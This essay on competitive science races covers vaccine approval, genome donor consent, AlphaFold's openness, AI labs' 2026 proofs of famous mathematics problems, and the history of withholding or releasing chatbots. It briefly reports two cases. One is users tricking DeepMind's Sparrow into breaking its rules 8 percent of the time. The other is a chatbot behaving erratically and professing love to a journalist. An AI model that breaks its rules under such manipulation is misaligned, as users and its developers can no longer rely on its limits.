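The early approval gained Russia little time. Russia vaccinated some soldiers and health workers in the autumn, but Moscow began mass vaccination only on 5 December, three days before Britain started using Pfizer's vaccine. The approval may also have reduced trust. In Levada Center polls that winter, about six in ten Russians said they did not want Sputnik V, though many already distrusted official medicine.

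Even a large trial can miss rare harms. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one or two recipients per 100,000, which doctors could detect only after millions of people had received it. A trial also tests a vaccine's design and cannot show that every later batch is sound, so catching a bad batch requires testing the batches themselves. Even if all 22,000 vaccinated people in a trial had received Cutter's vaccine, only about four would have developed polio at its recorded rate.

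### Whose DNA the genome projects used

The people most directly exposed in the genome race were those whose DNA the two sides sequenced. Venter later revealed that he was one of Celera's five donors and had supplied most of the DNA. He understood the risks better than almost anyone, so his consent is not in doubt, but as the project's leader he was not an anonymous volunteer. There is no good evidence that the race led him to use his own DNA.

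The HGP treated one of its donors worse. Twenty volunteers in Buffalo, New York, gave blood in 1997 after signing a form that said "we expect that no more than 10%" of the sequence would come from any one of them, a limit meant to help protect their anonymity. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation based on more than 100 archived documents, found that about 74 percent of the published draft came from one volunteer, a man known only as RP11, whom the project never informed.

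The decision came during the rush after Celera's launch. In September 1998, the month the HGP moved its completion date up to 2003, Francis Collins wrote to colleagues that he felt uneasy about the form. He noted that "expect" was not strictly a limit and asked, "how far can we push this?"

Participants disagree about whether haste was the cause. Collins and his colleague Eric Green told Undark that the main problem was technical, since combining DNA from ten people would have led to more errors. Collins said the competition with Celera was "not the driving factor at all". But Robert Waterston thought the technical problem was minor and said no second set of DNA was ready to use. Pieter de Jong, whose laboratory prepared the DNA, said there was no time to wait for his other sets, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy recalled, "We were panicking."

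The records mostly support Waterston and de Jong. De Jong's second set was unfinished in September 1998, and a Caltech group that was ready to start another set learned that there was little interest in more. Hurry is therefore the best explanation for the heavy reliance on RP11. Convenience must also have helped, because the RP11 donor's DNA still made up over 70 percent of the standard reference genome long after the race ended.

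Carelessness about consent also predated Celera, which was founded in 1998. Six of the eight main sets of DNA in the published draft dated from before the HGP adopted stricter rules on donors in 1996, and scientists had made at least some of them without proper consent or ethical review. One came from the body of a 19-year-old whose family had not specifically agreed to this use. Four came from de Jong himself, who had given blood in 1993 because he was in a hurry to apply for grants.

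An ethics board at the Buffalo hospital had to approve the wider use of RP11's DNA. Days before it met, Collins joined a call with its chairman and, according to another participant's notes, said that keeping to 10 percent would devastate the project's momentum. The board voted unanimously against contacting the donors, arguing that this could endanger RP11's anonymity and that delaying the genome would itself be unethical. Collins denies putting pressure on the board. Several ethicists told Undark that the donors should have been asked again, and one questioned whether a funder should have approached the chairman.

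Most of the experts Undark consulted thought RP11 had probably suffered no concrete harm. Anyone with a matching sample could identify him from 7 percent of the sequence as easily as from 70 percent. However, the promise on which he had agreed to take part was broken.

### Checks that the racers could not move

An independent check best separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. A product or claim has to pass it before people rely on it, and the competitors cannot overrule whoever controls it. The 1954 polio trial and the American Covid-19 trials had such a check, but Sputnik V did not, because the same ministry owned the developer and granted the approval. In Utah, no outsider had to approve the press conference, but the claim had to pass the federal panel's review before the $25 million could be granted.

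A formal check works only if the people running it have their own evidence and enough independence to enforce a delay. The government laboratory could legally refuse vaccine in April 1955, but for many lots it had to rely on the manufacturers' word. The ethics board in Buffalo had the consent form and still accepted the project's argument for speed.

Such a gate also reduces the pressure to rush. Crystallographers publish too early because a rival who skips a check may finish first, but skipping a check gains nothing if everyone has to pass it. This may be why nine competing drug companies pledged in September 2020 not to seek approval before they had results from large trials. They were under political pressure to hurry, and a shared rule protected each of them from a less careful rival.

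The main objection is that waiting can kill people too. More than 50,000 Americans died of Covid-19 between Pfizer's announcement of its first results on 9 November and the FDA's decision on 11 December. Earlier approval would have saved some of them, but only a small fraction, because doses were scarce and took weeks to give protection. The FDA could have shortened the wait by reviewing the data faster. Dropping the trial would have saved more time, but then nobody would have known whether the vaccine worked.

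## AI companies racing to solve scientific problems

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has given structural biologists an independent check on claims to predict a protein's shape. Every two years, its organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Competitors see only the amino acid sequences, and assessors compare their predictions with the real shapes, so competitors can't raise their scores by announcing early or keeping a method secret.

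In November 2020, AlphaFold 2, from the company now called Google DeepMind, won the CASP14 protein structure prediction contest with a median score of about 92 out of 100. The organisers regard a score of 90 as roughly comparable to experimental results. This left little doubt about AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and most later arguments have been about access.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind did not release its code straight away. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, working partly from what DeepMind had said at the contest, built a similar program called RoseTTAFold and posted a paper in June 2021. Days later, Hassabis announced that DeepMind would publish its method with open code. Both groups' papers came out on 15 July. DeepMind had submitted its paper in May, so Baker's group cannot have prompted it, though the group may have affected the timing or terms of its release.

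DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold model and the code to run it, but not the code to train a new one. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University later rebuilt the training code. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had put predictions for over 200 million proteins online, free even to companies. AlphaFold was trained on data from the Protein Data Bank, so it benefited greatly from the journals that required crystallographers to deposit their structures.

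AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs, which makes it more valuable to drug companies. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind provided a written outline of the algorithm but no code. Scientists could run a limited number of predictions a day on a website, but only for non-commercial use and with a short list of small molecules. Over 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. One of its organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had asked for the code but did not get it.

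The editors answered that private companies do most of the world's research and often publish none of it. *Science* had defended its deal with Celera in much the same way. But the protest had some effect. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so that November. Academics can now request the trained model for non-commercial work if they agree not to use its predictions to train a competing model.

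### The copies, and what Isomorphic Labs keeps

Other groups had not waited to build their own models. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November under terms that allow commercial use. On a common test of how well a program places a drug-like molecule in a protein, Chai-1 succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not. In early 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported that its open model Protenix-v1 beat AlphaFold 3 on several tests while using training data from the same period.

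DeepMind's restrictions delayed most users by months, compared with up to two years for the genes Celera sequenced. Meanwhile, several teams spent time and money rebuilding a program that already existed. Like the original, their copies do much worse on molecules unlike those they were trained on.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that shares a parent with DeepMind and is also run by Hassabis, says it has made progress on that weakness. In February 2026, it reported that its new drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard set of unfamiliar molecules. It published the scores but not the method, code or model, so outsiders cannot test the system themselves. They also lack a written outline like the one that made AlphaFold 3 fairly quick to copy. Isomorphic signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 that could be worth nearly $3 billion, and it has little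 reason to give their competitors the same tool.

Commercial ownership explains this change better than haste does. DeepMind was also competing for first place in 2020 but still released AlphaFold 2 openly. By 2024, its sister company had a drug business to protect. Similarly, Chai Discovery released Chai-1 openly but kept its 2025 antibody-design system private.

### A fluid problem solved in four days

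A mathematical proof is harder to sell than a drug. When AI companies began competing to solve famous open problems in 2026, they wanted publicity for their models, and they got it by publishing the proofs.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which gives a proof that a smooth flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official rules allow.

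OpenAI started work on the Millennium Prize problems because it thought others were ahead. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the problems had been solved. OpenAI then set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Autonomous copies of the model, called agents, solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. Roughly 10,000 agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

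The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems in their own time. In August, with a lot of help from AI, they proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. If the rumours were about them, they were exaggerated. Buckmaster had wanted weeks to make the machine-written proofs readable, but the two published the night before OpenAI did. He apologised for the quality of the write-ups, which he blamed on outside pressure.

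Rivalry therefore brought this result forward, but probably not by much, since OpenAI had a much better model and would presumably have tried it on famous problems before long. The rivalry also left mathematicians with a paper on the Euler equations that its author thought was badly written, and a dispute over who had taken what from whom.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The proofs themselves held up. OpenAI released its proof both as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof consists of a precise statement of the theorem and a series of steps, all written in code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, and however hurriedly they were written.

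Lean guarantees that the coded statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people have in mind. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula may not mean what it appears to mean. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, makes this point in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He thinks Lean has a good record and is not much worried about bugs in it, but he expects people to need time to learn to code theorems well. He also cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean proof and the written proof it accompanies may not correspond.

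A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that nobody has added an extra axiom, but this is much less work than checking a whole proof, which can be enormous. When Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. The Lean community certified it the next day, as recorded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed, followed five days after the first release. By early December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) treated the matter as settled and named P versus NP as the biggest problem left.

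Results stayed correct despite the race, largely because checking them was quick. OpenAI needed 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, about a fifth of the time it had taken to find the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival could publish at any moment and will do so in two weeks on average. Waiting 17 hours for the check then carries a 5 percent risk of being scooped, while spending six weeks on a readable paper carries a 95 percent risk. A company in a race will therefore check its proof and neglect the writing, which is what happened. Skipping the check would also gain the company very little, because a rival or a sceptical professor would soon ask for the Lean file.

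This protection covers only results that someone has written in Lean. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) points out that only some had Lean proofs. One manuscript without a Lean proof was about whether computers with very little memory gain anything from random choices. In that field, steps that any expert would accept can be very hard to code in Lean. OpenAI posted a Lean version of this proof about a week later, and until then readers had to check it in the traditional way.

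### Two refutations of one hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula lists conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Some methods are much better than trying all 2^n choices, but according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

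OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n × f(n)) steps, where f(n) shrinks towards zero roughly as log log n divided by the square root of log n. So no fixed c works, and the hypothesis is false. But f shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, f is 0.90 for a billion variables, 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

The algorithm's constants make it even slower. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the better version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended result. Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

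Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The paper dates the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and credits it to an internal Claude model working without human input. Without OpenAI's effort, the result might therefore have become public only slightly later, though OpenAI's announcement may have sped up the release of Anthropic's paper. Anthropic's proof added less assurance than the second detector at CERN did, because a computer had already checked OpenAI's proof.

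People outside both companies made the result easier to follow. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. They accepted a slower algorithm to make the argument clearer. They could start from OpenAI's proof because the company had published all of it, much as laboratories could build on the public draft of the genome.

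### Whether solving is the point

Many mathematicians were unhappy even though the proofs were correct. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists including Tao, was published three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medalists argue that companies now treat solving the problem as the goal, and that rushing to announce results leaves no time to identify the new methods or cite the people whose work made the results possible.

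A proof can be correct without helping its reader understand why the result is true. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He tells the story partly to defend OpenAI, since people wrote messy proofs long before AI did. He also thinks Claude writes better explanations than OpenAI's model, and he had Claude produce clearer versions of some of the October papers. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

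Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in a personal post that their objections "will not age well". The post appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published a week after the declaration, by which time over 7,000 people had signed it. Nguyen agrees that mathematics is valuable for the understanding it brings, but says standards of understanding have changed before. For instance, no single mathematician has fully absorbed the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is the work of many people and fills thousands of pages. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

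Nguyen is probably right that people will digest many of these proofs, and the simpler refutations from October support him. But his reply doesn't address the complaint about haste. The medallists are making two complaints, and only one is about racing. Missing citations and unreadable papers come from companies wanting to be first, and a few more weeks would fix many of them. The loss of good problems for students to learn on comes from AI being able to solve them, and it would happen even if a single company had no competitors and published well-written papers.

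Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao later described companies as "increasingly focused on the race" to build powerful autonomous AI, regardless of its value to society.

OpenAI changed its practice in October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to study each result. The shepherds for the Exponential Time Hypothesis include Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Sulston defended the daily release of genome data in similar terms, but the Human Genome Project also had a standard for its finished sequence, whereas nobody has set one for when an AI proof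 counts as explained.

A company gets much of its publicity before any of this work begins. Pearl (2026) covered the October announcement for Gizmodo in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* and admitted that he had "zero idea what I'm talking about".

### Who gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes dispute was partly about authorship. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. A shared paper is the obvious way to settle a near tie in an ordinary priority race, but here commercial rivalry got in the way.

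Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had taken up his and Alpöge's method after hearing of their progress. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer about training. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett quotes a denial from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though its approach to Navier–Stokes was similar to theirs. Both approaches derive from the work of two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

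There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the drafts. The suspicion that it did could still do harm, because researchers who compete with the maker of their tools have a new reason to keep secrets. Perkin-Elmer also sold equipment to its competitors in the genome race, but its sequencing machines did not send their results back to the company.

The companies also disagree about credit. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Credit helps scientists get jobs and grants, and Claude needs neither, so naming it mostly advertises Anthropic. But if Claude were left out, readers would think the human authors had done more than they did.

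### What outsiders can check

The companies have been most open about results that advertise their systems and least open about the systems themselves.

| Result | Public | Restricted or kept back |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | Method, code to run it, trained model | Code for training |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Method, code to run it (after six months) | Trained model for academics only, no commercial use |
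| Isomorphic's drug design system, 2026 | Test scores | Method, code, model |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | Paper, Lean proof, time taken | Model |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | Both companies' papers, OpenAI's Lean proof | Both models |

Not knowing how a result was found is less of a problem in mathematics than it would be in biology, because anyone can check the proof itself. The missing information matters more for judging what the AI can do. If a prompt contains the key idea, the person who wrote it deserves much of the credit. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Buckmaster says OpenAI took some time to tell him even the date of its first prompt.

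Failed attempts matter for the same reason. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release, and reports that the AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. OpenAI must therefore have tried more than 3,700 problems and failed on over 3,300. That rate is useful to anyone who might otherwise conclude from the headlines that AI can solve everything. A list of the failures would be even more useful, especially to a student choosing a problem to work on for four years.

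Hardly anyone outside the large companies could repeat the search. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on Navier–Stokes. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.3 million, more than the prize, which OpenAI says it will not claim.

### Disclosure about the models

AI companies used to publish much more about how their models worked. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in an open paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed its sources of training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 was about 100 pages long but included neither. OpenAI said it left out details of the design, hardware, data and training because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications"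 of such models.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much AI companies withhold details about their models for safety and how much to protect themselves from competitors. Publishing how to build a powerful model may help people who would misuse it, and it certainly helps competitors. But safety is a weaker reason for withholding some details, such as where the training data came from.

Google DeepMind also later became more cautious about publishing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to publish work on generative AI and could delay papers it considered strategic by six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. The company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. German laboratories were once allowed to delay the release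 of genome data for at least as long, but in 2026 six months is a long time in AI.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models.

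The 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. All three are businesses, so commercial ownership alone does not explain the secrecy. IBM sells AI mainly to other companies, which may want to know what data went into a model before they rely on it. IBM also earns much of its money from other things, so it has less to lose by being open, as Merck did when it paid for public gene data.

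## The plan to keep AI in the laboratory, and how it ended

AlphaFold does one scientific job and can't be used for general tasks such as writing essays or phishing emails. Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, "we would have left [AI] in the lab for longer", made more tools like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) also quotes him as preferring that the field had "stayed more of a scientific level", though he thought it had become too popular for that.

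### What Hassabis wanted

Hassabis gave fuller versions in two interviews in 2026. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that the best scientists should have built the last stages of AGI together, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. His model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He thought this might have taken one or two decades longer. In a conversation at Stanford in May, which McDowell (2026) published the following month, he put the delay at "maybe 10 years".

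The plan would have delayed only general AI, including chatbots. While the joint project went on, laboratories would have used its methods to build specialised systems for particular problems, such as finding drugs, new materials or sources of energy, and the public would still have got cures. He cites AlphaFold as evidence that this can work, since it uses many of the same ideas as general systems but only predicts the shapes of molecules.

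The comparison with CERN fits some of this well. Twelve European governments founded the laboratory in the 1950s, partly because none of them could easily afford a large accelerator alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN also lets teams compete in a controlled way, as it did with the two detector teams that searched for the Higgs boson, and Hassabis likewise wanted scientists to criticise one another's ideas. But the Higgs boson has no commercial value, and CERN has never had to stop a company from finding it first.

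Other people use the phrase "CERN for AI" for nearly the opposite purpose. In February 2025, the European Commission compared its plan for huge AI computing centres to CERN, but it wanted the centres to help European companies and researchers catch up. Hassabis's version is unusual in accepting that the technology would arrive later.

### How much of this DeepMind ever planned

The fullest history of the idea is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), for which the journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length. DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis hoped to manage the first step safely by gathering "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" to work on nothing else. The idea depended on having a single leading project, which people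 in the field call a "singleton". According to Mallaby, it came up "in conversation periodically", which makes it sound more like a recurring hope than a plan.

Mallaby likens the early version of the plan to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis made the comparison himself. Either model would have given scientists time to be careful, but outsiders could have checked the work only under the CERN model, because CERN publishes its research and the Manhattan Project was secret. It is unclear from Hassabis's recent interviews how much of the research he would have published, and a group worried about misuse would have had good reasons to publish little.

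DeepMind did take some practical steps. When it sold itself to Google in 2014 for about $650 million, it wanted computing power and the freedom to do long-term research, and it got both. By Mallaby's estimate, Google went on to spend nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research in London. DeepMind also set up a safety board, which met at Elon Musk's company SpaceX in 2015. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans and, in Mallaby's telling, used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis by helping to start a rival, OpenAI, that December. (Mallaby had far more access to Hassabis than to Musk. OpenAI's founders said they did not want one profit-making company to control AI.)

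DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for more independence. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed. The founders had wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology.

So Hassabis's regret is more than hindsight, but no other laboratory had agreed to join a shared project, and no government had agreed to pay for one. He told the Stanford audience what he would have done if he "could have waved a magic wand". In the meantime, keeping general AI in the laboratory depended on DeepMind staying well ahead, and Mallaby says the company did not really worry about competition until ChatGPT. *Book review* adds that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve just by getting bigger.

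### The models that companies held back

Between 2019 and 2022, several companies built language models and did not immediately release them. They had no agreement with each other to do this, and their reasons differed.

OpenAI, then still a non-profit, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, well enough to produce passable fake news stories. OpenAI published only a small version at first, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It watched for misuse between releases and said it had found no strong evidence of any. Cornell researchers helped by testing how believable people found the text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size, so the last release added little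 to what a forger could already do.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The company did get attention, but it also kept its promise and released everything within nine months. By then, two young researchers had already built a copy.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came out in June 2020, after the company had created a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Customers could use the model on OpenAI's servers but not download it. OpenAI said it did this because selling access would pay for its research and because keeping the model on its own servers would let it cut off anyone who misused it.

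Google was slower to let the public use its chatbots. In January 2020, it described a chatbot called Meena but declined to offer a public demonstration because it had not solved problems with safety and bias. In May 2021, it presented a successor, LaMDA, and warned that language models could repeat hateful or misleading material from their training text. Two of the chatbots' engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused because the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to start a chatbot company. In August 2022, Google opened LaMDA to small groups through an app with three narrow demonstrations, one of which was meant to stay on the topic of dogs.

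Google also worried about its reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said the company had far more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers, CNBC reported. That worry overlaps with concern for users, whom wrong answers would mislead.

Google also had a commercial reason for caution, though its executives did not cite it. Advertising, much of it beside search results, brought in about four-fifths of its parent company's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for paid links, and each answer costs more to produce. A company with a profitable product has less to gain from releasing something that might replace it, and Hassabis has since described Google's situation as a "classic innovator's dilemma", according to Fortune (2026). Nobody outside Google can say how much this delayed LaMDA.

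DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in a paper in September 2022. Sparrow could search the web and cite evidence, but people who tried to trick it into breaking its rules succeeded 8 percent of the time. DeepMind called it a research model and kept it in the laboratory.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, gave the reason closest to Hassabis's. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, Anthropic said that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic published this explanation only afterwards, and it makes the company look good. Still, by waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a product that millions of people turned out to want.

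Hassabis offers a less noble reason for the industry's restraint. He told Abram that DeepMind had "fairly equivalent systems" when ChatGPT appeared, but that people who build such systems know the flaws so well that they don't realise how useful others might find them. If he is right, some of these models stayed in the laboratory because their makers misjudged demand, and that kind of restraint was bound to end as soon as somebody released one to the public.

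### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Its model was only a modest advance on ones OpenAI's customers had been using for months, but ChatGPT was easy to talk to and anyone could try it. It had a million users within five days.

Fear of a rival affected the timing. *Book review* reports Mallaby's finding that OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. In February 2023, the New York Times had similarly reported that OpenAI's executives worried competitors would upstage them before their next model, GPT-4, was ready, and gave staff about two weeks to prepare a chatbot. OpenAI later started work on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that were also exaggerated. Like the structural biologists who overestimated their chance of being scooped, OpenAI was responding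 to what it believed about its competitors.

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. By January, according to the New York Times, the company planned to show more than 20 new AI products that year, had set up a "green lane" to speed up their ethical review, and intended to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept. On 6 February 2023, it announced a chatbot called Bard, based on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

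Bard opened to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested it before release had called it "a pathological liar", and that one had found its scuba diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. The technology still did not meet the safety standards Google had applied to LaMDA in 2021, but Google accepted more risk because a rival had released first.

On 20 April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Hassabis. Their researchers then worked together on Gemini, a general model for Google's products, and Google released it that December. Mallaby visited Hassabis while ChatGPT was going viral and recalls him saying, "this is war." Yet Hassabis was also asking everyone to slow down. In *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, which Time published in January 2023, he compared some AI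 developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

Google had owned DeepMind for almost nine years when ChatGPT was released, and for most of that time it had paid for research on games and proteins without making DeepMind build a chatbot. A commercial owner could therefore keep general AI in the laboratory, at least while it had plenty of money and no close rival. The competition that followed ChatGPT ended this arrangement. DeepMind's scientific work continued, but it now had to share people and computers with the effort to build general AI products.

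### The case for releasing AI gradually

OpenAI defends early release as safer as well as beneficial. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to see what the systems do, adjust the economy and write laws while mistakes still do fairly little harm. He wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", in which the company releases a system, learns from its use and improves the next one.

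Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes twice as capable every year. If a company releases a model each year, society has to adapt to one doubling at a time. If the company instead keeps everything in the laboratory for ten years and then releases the result, society has to adapt to ten doublings at once, or about a 1,000-fold increase in capability. Hassabis's specialised tools would have prepared doctors and chemists for part of this change, but taught most people little about living with general AI.

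However, the example assumes that releasing AI does not affect how fast it improves. ChatGPT attracted enormous investment. If that money doubles the pace, each yearly release is a fourfold jump, and society has five years to adapt instead of ten, though the steps are still smaller than a single leap. Gradual release therefore gives society more time only if it does not speed up research too much.

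Altman's second argument is that the benefits of AGI, access to it and control over it should be widely and fairly shared. If a small group of scientists held the only advanced AI, everyone else would have to trust them and whoever paid them. Specialised tools would spread some of the benefits, but the group would decide which tools to build. A student or small business with a problem that nobody in the laboratory had thought of would have no tool for it.

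OpenAI also argues that a developer cannot find every fault in advance. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A million users with one conversation each will see it about ten times. Evidence from two releases supports this. OpenAI had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation, but in March 2022 it reported that the misuse it had caught was much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and within days users found that it behaved very strangely in long conversations. It told one journalist that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions.

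This way of finding faults works well when they are minor and the company can fix them quickly. In the example, though, ten people have already received the dangerous advice. Mass vaccination revealed the rare clotting disorder caused by AstraZeneca's vaccine in the same way, but only after a large trial had shown that the vaccine was reasonably safe. Chatbots did not have to pass a comparable trial. OpenAI itself waited before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, spending more than six months testing and adjusting it. The company also earns money from releasing its models, so its argument deserves the same scepticism as Google's stated reasons for holding LaMDA back.

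Hassabis accepts much of this case. He told Abram that competition had brought faster progress, and that the public could now use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories. He thought it was probably better for people to encounter AI gradually than to have AGI arrive as a shock. He also agreed that developers can't fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it, however good their own testing is. But he objects to the competitive pressure. At Stanford he called it a prisoners' dilemma, because a company that takes longer to make its system safer loses ground to one that releases its system and waits to see what happens.

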